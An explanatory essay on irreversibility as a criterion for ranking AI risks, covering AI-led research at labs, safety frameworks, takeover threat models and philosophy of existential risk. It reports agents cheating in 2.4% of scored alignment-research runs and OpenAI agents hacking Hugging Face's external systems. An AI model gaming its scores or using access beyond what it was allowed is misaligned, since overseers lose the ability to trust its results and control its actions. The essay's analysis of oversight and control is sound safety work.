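# Irreversibility as a criterion for dividing AI research labor among AI risks

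## The choice: which danger should AI research labor work on first

Irreversibility is one proposed criterion for deciding which dangers AI systems doing safety research should work on first. Its proponents would direct scarce research effort to harms people can't recover from before harms they can. One argument based on this criterion gives top priority to the danger that AI systems will take power from humans and keep it.

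Which danger AI research labor should work on first has become a practical question because AI companies now use their own AI systems to do much of their research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". Most of that work goes into building the next model, but some goes into safety, and someone has to decide which safety problems it should address.

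AI research labor here means research that AI systems do, such as searching the literature, writing code, running experiments, and analyzing the results. A company can direct it at almost any problem. The same agents (programs in which a model plans and acts over many steps) could spend a week making a model better at mathematics, finding out why it deceives users, or looking for ways to detect a new pathogen.

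### How much of it there is

The most detailed public figures come from the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a model at AL3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

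OpenAI counted hours instead. In *Research acceleration* (2026) it reported that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, taking a workday as eight hours. Before June the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced human several days. Agent-workdays measure running time, not the value of the work, and OpenAI cautioned that overall research progress would probably not keep pace with such metrics.

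Neither company's figures show whether this labor is good at safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested that directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave teams of five Claude agents one alignment failure at a time, meaning a way in which a model doesn't pursue the goals its makers intend, such as deception, flattery of the user or obedience to disguised harmful requests. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score, repeating this for up to 48 hours. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

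For all ten failures, the leading method also outperformed the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method outperformed them on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

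The comparison favors the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and Chen and colleagues decline to treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs in which they found cheating. Their choice of problems matters more for deciding what to work on. They chose problems that already had benchmarks, which they contrast with problems where success is hard to judge, such as supervising a system on work that its supervisors cannot easily check.

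All of these numbers are self-reported, and Anthropic's own researchers took part in the Chen study. The best outside check came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviewed company staff between August and October. According to *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI used in research, though it called that share highly uncertain.

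Outsiders cannot fully check this either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

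### Why the labor is scarce

AI research labor is scarce even with 30,000 agents running at once, because each agent needs computing power (compute) to run and more to carry out its experiments, and every other project in the company needs the same chips. Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

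In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of possible dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop. So compute freed from one project is quickly put to other uses and does not stay available for safety teams.

Human attention is the other bottleneck, and perhaps the tighter one. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* describes Anthropic's finding that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing most of the code.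 Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If review takes a fifth of a project's time, the project would go only five times faster even if AI did everything else instantly.

The difficulty of checking AI-produced results may hurt safety research more than most work, because a wrong result that looks right can do harm. The agents in the Chen study produced more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, so the researchers made each agent write a short paper on its method before seeing any result and had a second model compare the paper with the code. This saves human time but means partly trusting another AI.

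Calendar time also matters, because adding workers cannot speed up research in which one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that a year or two of slowdown will be enough to bring the risk very low. He argues that it would take many years, even allowing for companies' plans to use AI to accelerate safety research.

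### Useful, but not yet dangerous

Timing matters because the best period for using this labor may be short. It begins when AI systems can take over safety research that people would otherwise have to do, and it ends when some system could cause a catastrophe without human help. During this period, people can use an AI researcher that is unreliable or even badly motivated, because they can still catch its mistakes and survive the ones they miss. Afterwards, they would depend on research from systems that might be working against them.

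The Chen study is evidence that the period has opened, at least for problems with clear benchmarks. As for whether it is still open, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This judgment covers only one company's models and one class of risk, and the models have changed since.

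Nobody knows when the period will end. On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote at the end of November that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be able to in the near future.

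The labor that could make AI safer also makes it more capable, so using it freely brings the end of the period closer. Developers can delay that end. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* describes a 14-day wait that Anthropic will impose before a new frontier model may help improve its successors, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also put off the initial training of its next model from November to January.

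The words "by themselves" also matter, because a model that poses no threat on its own may still greatly help a person who wants to do harm. The period can therefore be safe from models acting alone while misuse is already a danger.

### Three families of risk

The dangers that compete for AI research labor fall into three families, which differ in who or what does the damage.

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take decisive power from humans and keep it. This has not happened, but a far smaller incident has. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in summer 2026 OpenAI found its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its controls. The agents did not gain lasting power, and humans could still shut them down, which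 would not be possible in a takeover.

Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately using AI. Researchers worry most that a model could give someone the expertise to make a dangerous pathogen for use as a weapon. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rightly treats this risk separately from loss of control, since the remedies differ. He writes that whether a model can help build a weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Loss of control depends on how carefully they train the model and how well they can see what is happening inside it.

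Structural disruption is harm that comes from how AI changes the economy, politics or culture, without any one actor intending it. Anthropic's hiring is a small example. Business Today reported that junior technical hiring there had fallen from 27% to 9%, presumably as a share of all technical hires, while engineers passed entry-level tasks to AI. One company's hiring is not a catastrophe, but if most employers did the same, fewer people would learn the work well enough to check what AI produces, and no single employer would have chosen that outcome.

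### The argument, the reply and the people who choose

The case for putting takeover first is that if misaligned AI systems took decisive power, no one would be able to correct the mistake. Misuse and structural disruption can be terrible, but they usually leave people who can respond, repair and learn. So while AI research labor is scarce, it should go first to preventing takeover, and more capable AI can help with the other risks later.

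Critics reply that an engineered pandemic, a human power grab or a slow loss of human influence might be just as permanent as an AI takeover, in which case irreversibility does not single out takeover. They add that permanence alone does not determine where the next hour of labor should go, because that also depends on how likely the loss is, how much the work would help, and whether it could wait.

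Developers currently make most of these choices because they own the best models and much of the compute. They do so more through budgets than through declarations. Anthropic, for example, gives 6% of its research compute to safety, though the published figure does not show how that share is divided among the three families. Developers also set priorities by assigning staff. During the delay to its next model, Anthropic moved people to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

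Funders have more options than they used to. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues report, running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960 in model usage, not counting the GPUs for training. A foundation or university can afford many such runs and can use them to study a problem that no developer has a commercial reason to work on. But it will usually rent a developer's model, and it still has to pay people to check the results.

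Governments can fund research directly or set conditions on those who do it. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and the president dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" after Amodei called for regulation in September. OpenAI wants a legal requirement that companies publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself. The public would then know how fast AI research labor is growing, but companies would still decide which danger it works on.

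## What "irreversible" means, and how AI companies test for it

The case for prioritizing AI takeover depends on the claim that nobody could undo it. But people use "irreversible" in at least five senses, and a danger can be irreversible in one sense but not in another. The tests in AI companies' safety policies make the meaning even less clear, because they treat harms that happen quickly the same as harms that nobody can repair.

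### Five meanings of the word

Sometimes "irreversible" describes what happens to victims. Every death is irreversible, whether it comes from a pandemic or a car crash, so this sense can't help anyone choose between fatal risks, and only the number of deaths would separate them.

Sometimes "irreversible" describes a process that nobody can stop. In 2003 health authorities ended the outbreak of SARS, a close relative of Covid-19, by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. The same methods failed against Covid-19 in most countries, largely because people passed the virus on before they felt ill. A process that is easy to stop in its first week can be impossible to stop in its tenth, so it matters how early people notice it.

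A situation can be irreversible even if nothing gets worse. For example, daily life in a police state may be stable for decades while the rulers control every means of removing them from power.

Philosophers who write about the long-term future usually define it more strictly, as a loss from which civilization as a whole never recovers. A century under a police state in one country would fall well short of that if the rest of the world kept developing.

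Speed is different from irreversibility, though people also call a harm irreversible when it comes too fast for anyone to respond. A grid failure, for example, can black out a whole region in seconds, but engineers may restore power by evening.

Company policies mostly use a related term, "irremediable". A change is irreversible if people cannot restore the earlier state at any feasible cost or within a relevant time. A harm is irremediable if no feasible measure can stop or repair it once it has begun. For example, the spread of Covid-19 is probably irreversible, but vaccines and treatments removed much of the danger, so much of the harm was remediable.

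### Existential catastrophe

The strictest standard comes from two philosophers who study threats to humanity as a whole. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction of ...". It describes four ways this could happen. Humanity could die out, or it could survive but stagnate and never reach technological maturity, which is roughly the highest level of productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. It could also reach maturity in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it in good shape and later ruin itself.

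*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord lists three forms: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, and a permanent dystopia.

Both philosophers measure the loss against what could have happened rather than against the present. So a disaster that killed half of humanity would not be existential if the survivors eventually rebuilt. A world richer and more comfortable than today's could still be an existential catastrophe if it had permanently closed off nearly everything better.

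Both definitions describe what can be called a "permanent loss", meaning extinction or a state of civilization that never regains most of what it could have achieved. Extinction is permanent because nobody is left to recover, but people living through any other kind of loss could only guess whether it was permanent. It is therefore more useful to describe a catastrophe by its finality, the probability that it is a permanent loss once it has happened. Extinction has a finality of 100%. Every other catastrophe has a lower finality, and much of the disagreement about which danger comes first is about how much lower.

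### Reversible at what cost, how soon and by whom

Irreversibility comes in degrees, most obviously in how much it would cost to undo the damage. A landowner released about two dozen rabbits in the Australian state of Victoria in 1859, and their descendants overran most of the continent. Australians have fought them with fences, poison and imported viruses, but nobody has a realistic plan for removing them all. On Macquarie Island, a small Australian territory about halfway to Antarctica, the authorities removed every rabbit, rat and mouse for about 25 million Australian dollars. The island covers about 128 square kilometers, and the mainland is some 60,000 times larger. The biology is the same in both places, so the mainland invasion is irreversible because removing the rabbits would cost too much.

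What counts as feasible also depends on the stakes. A government might spend a trillion dollars to get rid of a lethal pathogen even if it will not spend a billion to get rid of rabbits.

Time is harder to judge, because a very long loss and a permanent one look alike at the start. Suppose people under a worldwide dictatorship have a 10% chance of escaping it in each century. The chance that it survives *n* centuries is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 35% after ten centuries and 0.5% after fifty. That would be appalling, but the finality is close to zero, provided humanity survives that long and can still achieve most of what it could have done before. Now suppose the rulers learn from every failed revolt, so the chance of escape halves each century, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. This regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever, but during the first century nobody could tell it apart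 from the other one. The finality depends almost entirely on whether escape gets harder over time, which is one reason lock-in, where rulers, values or institutions become stable for a very long time, needs its own discussion.

A claim that something is irreversible is also incomplete unless it specifies who would be unable to reverse it. A dictator can resign, and an AI system that had seized power could in principle hand it back. These states are irreversible because those in power don't want to give it up and the people who want to end their rule can't make them. When people call a misaligned takeover irreversible, they mean that humans could not reverse it.

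### Four cases

The following table applies the five meanings to four examples.

| | Can anyone undo the harm to victims? | Can anyone stop the process? | Can people leave the resulting state? | Is it a permanent loss? | Is it too fast for a response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | No, for those who died | Not the spread, after the first weeks | Yes, the emergency ended, though the virus remains | No | Partly: it spread in weeks, and vaccines took most of a year |
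| Leaked model weights | Depends on how people use them | No, once copies circulate | No, but the model becomes outdated | Not by itself | Yes, copying takes hours |
| An entrenched dictatorship | No, for lives and years lost | Sometimes, early on | Often, but only after decades | Only if it is worldwide and never ends | Usually not |
| A released self-spreading organism | No, for species it wipes out | Only while it is confined to a small area | Rarely | Almost certainly not, if it only damages ecosystems | Usually not |

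People could not undo the Covid-19 pandemic, but they could recover from it. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Recovery was possible because laboratories, factories and governments kept working throughout. A worse pandemic might disable some of them, which could make it much harder to recover from.

Leaked weights are the reverse case, because the leak is irreversible but may do no harm. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware. When Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers in early 2023, someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. Meta could ask websites to take them down, but it could not recall the copies. LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and no catastrophe followed. If the model had been able to walk a novice through making a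 pathogen, the leak would have been just as irreversible but far more dangerous. Irreversibility therefore makes something a priority only when it comes with serious harm.

Calling a dictatorship irreversible is a forecast, and such forecasts have a mixed record. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years, but the country adopted a democratic constitution three years after his death. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s. An observer in 1960 would have had little basis for predicting which regime would last.

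Remedies can wear off. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus, which killed most of the rabbits it infected. Over the following years the survivors became more resistant, the virus became milder, and rabbit numbers rose again. Unlike a static problem, a self-spreading organism adapts to attempts to fix it. People who release one on purpose, for example to spread an altered gene through a wild population, need to be sure of its design beforehand.

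### How AI companies test for it

AI companies need a working test because they can't prepare equally for every danger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company gives a capability its closest scrutiny, as a "Tracked Category", only if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** It can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
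- **Severe.** The harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new.** Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools that existed without frontier AI, for instance in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

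Three capabilities qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests covered models for these capabilities and promises adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the "High" level. At the "Critical" level, it also promises safeguards during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

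OpenAI describes self-improvement as a "potentially irremediable" risk because capabilities might accelerate quickly in a way that is hard to track. New risks, including risks to human control of the system itself, might then appear faster than the company's oversight could catch them. Faster research harms nobody directly, so the irremediable harm would come a step or two after the capability that OpenAI measures.

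An irreversible danger can still fail the test for the top tier because nobody can measure it well. OpenAI puts several capabilities that a takeover would probably require into a lower tier, the "Research Categories". They include long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. OpenAI says its threat models, or worked-out accounts of how a harm could come about, are not yet mature enough in these areas.

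OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier framework from Meta partly informed its criteria. The second version of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026), has four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The last is worded almost the same as OpenAI's. Meta also mentions irreversibility under "catastrophic", a term it reserves for outcomes with large, devastating and "potentially irreversible" effects. Meta says some catastrophic harms will not meet all four criteria because they "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It calls these harms serious and leaves them to its other safety processes.

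Meta tracks loss of control alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and it defines loss of control as irreversible. People can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world, and they "cannot feasibly regain" the power to do so. The July hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not count, because people stopped the agents.

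OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document explaining how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, has no such condition. It defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes a model evading its developer's controls. The Hugging Face incident arguably fits that definition. Two companies reporting on "loss of control" may therefore be counting quite different events.

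Nobody can test directly for a loss that humans could never reverse, because a positive result would mean the loss had already happened. Meta instead watches for two failures that it thinks would come before such a loss in many scenarios: losing the ability to evaluate a system before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it during operation. A company could recover from either by stopping and rebuilding its tests or monitors. This seems a sensible way to handle irreversible dangers, because it looks for the last point at which people can still recover.

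### What "or" lets in

A harm meets the criterion that OpenAI and Meta share if it is either immediate or irreversible. An attack that shut down a country's payment systems and cost $300 billion in a week would qualify because it was immediate, even if engineers repaired everything within a year. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a smaller harm of this kind in July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, and technicians had most of them running again in a week or two. The losses were far too small to meet OpenAI's standard for severity.

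The catastrophic outcomes that Meta tracks include significant financial loss from large-scale, AI-run scams such as "pig butchering", in which a fraudster spends weeks or months winning a victim's trust before taking the money. Each victim may feel the loss at once and never recover the money, but for society as a whole the harm is gradual, and banks, police and courts can reduce it. If such fraud counts as irreversible, the criterion excludes very little that a company wants to include.

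There is a reasonable argument for treating very fast harms and irremediable harms alike. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists "Velocity and Irreversibility" among four features that make a risk suitable for these frameworks. The term means that impacts could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered". According to the Forum, such risks usually give developers too little warning to react. A response to a very fast harm comes too late, and a response to an irremediable harm does not work, so developers need to prevent both by finishing their tests and safeguards before release.

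That reasoning suits these policies, which set out what must be in place before a company trains or releases a model. It is much less useful for deciding which risk should get the next hour of AI research labor. A fast, repairable cyberattack and a permanent loss of human control both call for prevention, but people could learn from the mistake only in the case of the cyberattack. A company may therefore track reversible risks, so the presence of cyberattacks on its list is not evidence that they are as irreversible as an AI takeover.

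The Forum itself shifts between the two ideas. Its introduction describes the policies as focused on risks that are "severe and irreversible", but the feature it lists two pages later requires only that impacts be instantaneous or *potentially* irreversible. It says chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats can cause irreversible harm, while for cyberattacks it mentions widespread disruption to essential services.

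Slow harms are less likely to meet the criterion, although its logic does not exclude them. Taken literally, it covers any gradual harm that nobody could repair. But Meta treats gradual unfolding as itself a reason why a harm might not qualify. Even the literal reading has a timing problem, because the test applies to a harm "once realized", and a gradual harm has no clear moment when that happens. A company would leave the harm off its list in the early years, when people could still repair it, and adding it after nobody could would be pointless. This matters most for the slow loss of human influence, where each step might be easy to reverse but the sum of the steps might not be.

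### The dispute over persuasion

The criterion has caused the most argument over persuasion. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, tracked the risk that a model could become dangerously good at changing people's minds, up to the point where it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and did not make it a Research Category.

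OpenAI gave two reasons. Many of the problems need society-wide answers, such as laws on labeling AI-generated content, and persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria. OpenAI did not specify which criterion it fails, but the explanation refers to the definition of severe harm, so the problem may have been the size of the damage rather than whether it could be repaired. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the change, OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (its published guidelines for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

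Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion was the only technical ground for excluding persuasion. He agreed that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, a company has good reason to leave it out. But he objected that persuasion might not be that kind of harm, because the people who would have to undo it might no longer want to. Voters who have been manipulated into believing something false do not campaign to have the manipulation reversed, and they may vote against anyone who tries to reverse it.

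The objection shows that "feasible" is not precise enough. A remedy such as an election, a court order or an off switch can be available and easy to use, yet go unused because the people who control it don't see a problem. Ord allows for this in *The Precipice*. Some of the dystopias he describes last because people cannot coordinate to change them, some because a small group enforces them, and some because people mistakenly want them. People living in the last kind would not see it as a catastrophe.

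The strength of the objection depends on how complete the persuasion would have to be. Ordinary propaganda leaves many people unconvinced, and they can help undo its effects, as can rival parties, foreign newspapers and a next generation that grows up with different information. This has happened before, though often slowly. For persuasion to be irremediable, an AI system would have to win over enough of these people, or the particular officials who could intervene, and keep them won over. Nobody has shown that a system can do that. A defender of OpenAI's decision could fairly reply that the scenario does not qualify because it is not yet plausible or measurable, but that would be a reason to study it further under the Research Categories, which exist for that purpose, so Mowshowitz has the better case on this point.

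European rules have since brought the subject back into OpenAI's policies. The company's May 2026 governance framework covers four "systemic risks", one of which is harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. The framework also sets a far lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and its definition does not depend on whether anyone could repair the damage.

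Being on the list has not yet led to much testing. OpenAI sets out three tiers of increasing capability for each of the other systemic risks, but for manipulation it describes its approach as exploratory and gives no tiers. It argues that monitoring after release handles many of these risks better than evaluating models beforehand. That may well be right for current influence campaigns, which investigators can find and shut down. But monitoring helps only if people can still notice the harm and reverse it, and Mowshowitz doubts that they can.

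OpenAI has also revised the Model Spec, one of the places where it moved its handling of persuasion in 2025. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the October 29, 2026 version rests on five values, including human agency, and under it models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

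### The promised rewrite

The criterion may change or be dropped. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

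The new version does not seem to have appeared by the end of November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and it still used the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 update. The announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between October 7 and November 9 include the new Model Spec but no new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, described new procedures, including a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It remains unknown whether OpenAI will keep "instantaneous or irremediable", drop it, or split it in two.

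OpenAI's November 30 proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, called for shared industry standards under which developers could pass successive capability thresholds only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. It favored thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI considers the closest available approximation to a model's IQ. Because such a threshold applies to a model's general ability, a developer would not first have to decide which harms to list or whether each one is repairable. But OpenAI's stated reason for having thresholds was about irreversibility, in the sense of a state that people cannot leave. It wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control ...".

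## Why a loss that cannot be undone counts for more

When OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, it was assuming that a permanent loss is far worse than one people can recover from. There are three main arguments for this. First, a permanent loss is larger because it takes away everything that would have followed. Second, nobody gets to learn from it. Third, a choice that people can't undo gives up the chance to choose again with better information. The arguments rest on different assumptions, so a person can reject one and keep the others.

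### Everything that would have followed

The best-known argument about the size of the loss comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so a war that killed everyone would prevent nearly all of the history that civilization could have had.

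With 8 billion people alive, the second war kills 80 million more than the first. But if the Earth kept supporting 8 billion people who each lived 80 years, about 100 million would be born every year. Over a billion years that comes to about 10<sup>17</sup> people, more than 12 million times the number alive now.

Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would count the happiness those people would have had. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress toward a just world. They would agree because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries.

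Parfit's ranking depends on how likely the survivors of the 99% war are to rebuild. Suppose that war has a finality of *f*, meaning a probability *f* that civilization never recovers, and that the future is worth *V*. Leaving aside the deaths themselves, going from peace to the 99% war loses *f* × *V* on average, and going from there to extinction loses the remaining (1 − *f*) × *V*. The second loss is larger only if *f* is below one half. If the survivors had a 40% chance of recovering, *f* would be 0.6, and the ordinary intuition that the first loss is larger would be right.

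When *V* is this large, small differences in finality also outweigh large differences in deaths. On this reasoning, a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity with a finality of 1% is about ten times worse than one that kills half of humanity with a finality of 0.1%. But nobody knows how to tell a finality of 0.1% from one of 1%, so the comparison depends mostly on the number that is hardest to estimate.

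Nick Bostrom turned the argument into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people acting for the good of everyone should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He had earlier written that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's well-being and are neutral about risk, according to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*.

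Maxipok ignores permanent losses that fall short of a catastrophe. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object that it assumes a "Dichotomy", in which possible futures cluster at two extremes with little in between. In one of their examples, governments could merge into a world government that cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but locks in authoritarian control and makes all future civilization 5% less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, the status quo is worth 99 on average and the world government 95. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the right choice, but on these numbers it would be better only if the risk of extinction under the status quo were above 5%.

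This is a good objection, and it also applies to finality, which counts a loss as permanent only if civilization never regains *most* of what it could have achieved. Losing 5% of that forever is also irreversible, and it is an enormous loss if the future is as large as Parfit thought.

### How much future is there to lose?

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that a dangerous world does not have such a long future to lose. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it will survive four centuries on average, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to five. With a risk of 1% per century, it would raise the average from 99 to 100. Whatever the constant risk, making this century perfectly safe adds one century to the average.

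The gain is astronomical only if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% in this century but 0.01% in every later one, removing this century's risk raises civilization's expected survival from 8,000 centuries to 10,000. Some people expect the risk to fall like this, because a civilization that survived the arrival of advanced AI might use it to protect itself or might spread to other planets. That forecast could be right, but anyone who thinks dangerous inventions will keep coming should give the size argument much less weight.

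Other critics accept that the future may be long but deny that it should count for so much. On one common view, people who never exist miss nothing, so preventing their lives wrongs nobody. Someone with this view will judge the two wars mainly by who dies in them, and the 99% war already kills about 7.9 billion of the 8 billion.

This disagreement can reverse the order of two risks. Suppose a hypothetical pandemic has a 10% chance of happening, a death toll of 1 billion and a finality of 1%, while a hypothetical takeover has a 1% chance of happening and would kill everyone. If only people alive today count, the pandemic is worse, because it causes 100 million deaths on average and the takeover causes 80 million. If the future counts too, the takeover is ten times worse, because it brings a 1% chance of permanent loss and the pandemic brings a 0.1% chance.

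Parfit did not claim to have settled the question. He pointed out that today's decisions affect which people will be born, so a reckless policy may leave nobody worse off, because the people who suffer from it would not otherwise have existed. He still believed such policies were wrong, but admitted he had not found the principle that explains why. He also refused to judge outcomes by total happiness alone, because that implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than 10 billion people with very good lives.

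Parfit considered a compromise in which extra happy lives stop adding value once a period has enough of them. This would do little to weaken his comparison of the two wars, because the limit applies to each period separately and a billion years contains ten million centuries. He thought the compromise failed anyway, because it limits the value of happy lives but not the badness of wretched ones. If even one person in 10 billion had a life not worth living, a large enough population in one period would make things worse overall, while the same people spread over many centuries would make things much better. He could not believe that the timing mattered so much.

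### No second attempt

The argument from learning doesn't depend on future generations. Engineers make many things safe by studying how they fail. In 1954 two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight within three months, killing all 56 people on board. Investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue in the cabin, and manufacturers used that knowledge in later aircraft. People can learn from a failure this way only if they survive it and remain in control, so that they can change the design. *Nick Bostrom an introduction*, an outline of his work, summarizes one of his papers as arguing that innovation proceeds largely by trial and error, and that the errors become more catastrophic as technology becomes more powerful.

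People have to do all the safety work for a harm of this kind beforehand, because they won't get a chance to respond better next time. They also can't estimate its probability from past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, because a permanent loss of human control can happen at most once.

But people can learn from errors they survive. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did not end in nuclear war, and the next year the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications line between their capitals. OpenAI changed its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The weight of the learning argument therefore depends on how closely small failures resemble the large one. Trial and error still works reasonably well if survivable versions of every disaster come first and people act on them. It fails if the first serious error is also the last, or if people draw the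 wrong lesson from smaller ones.

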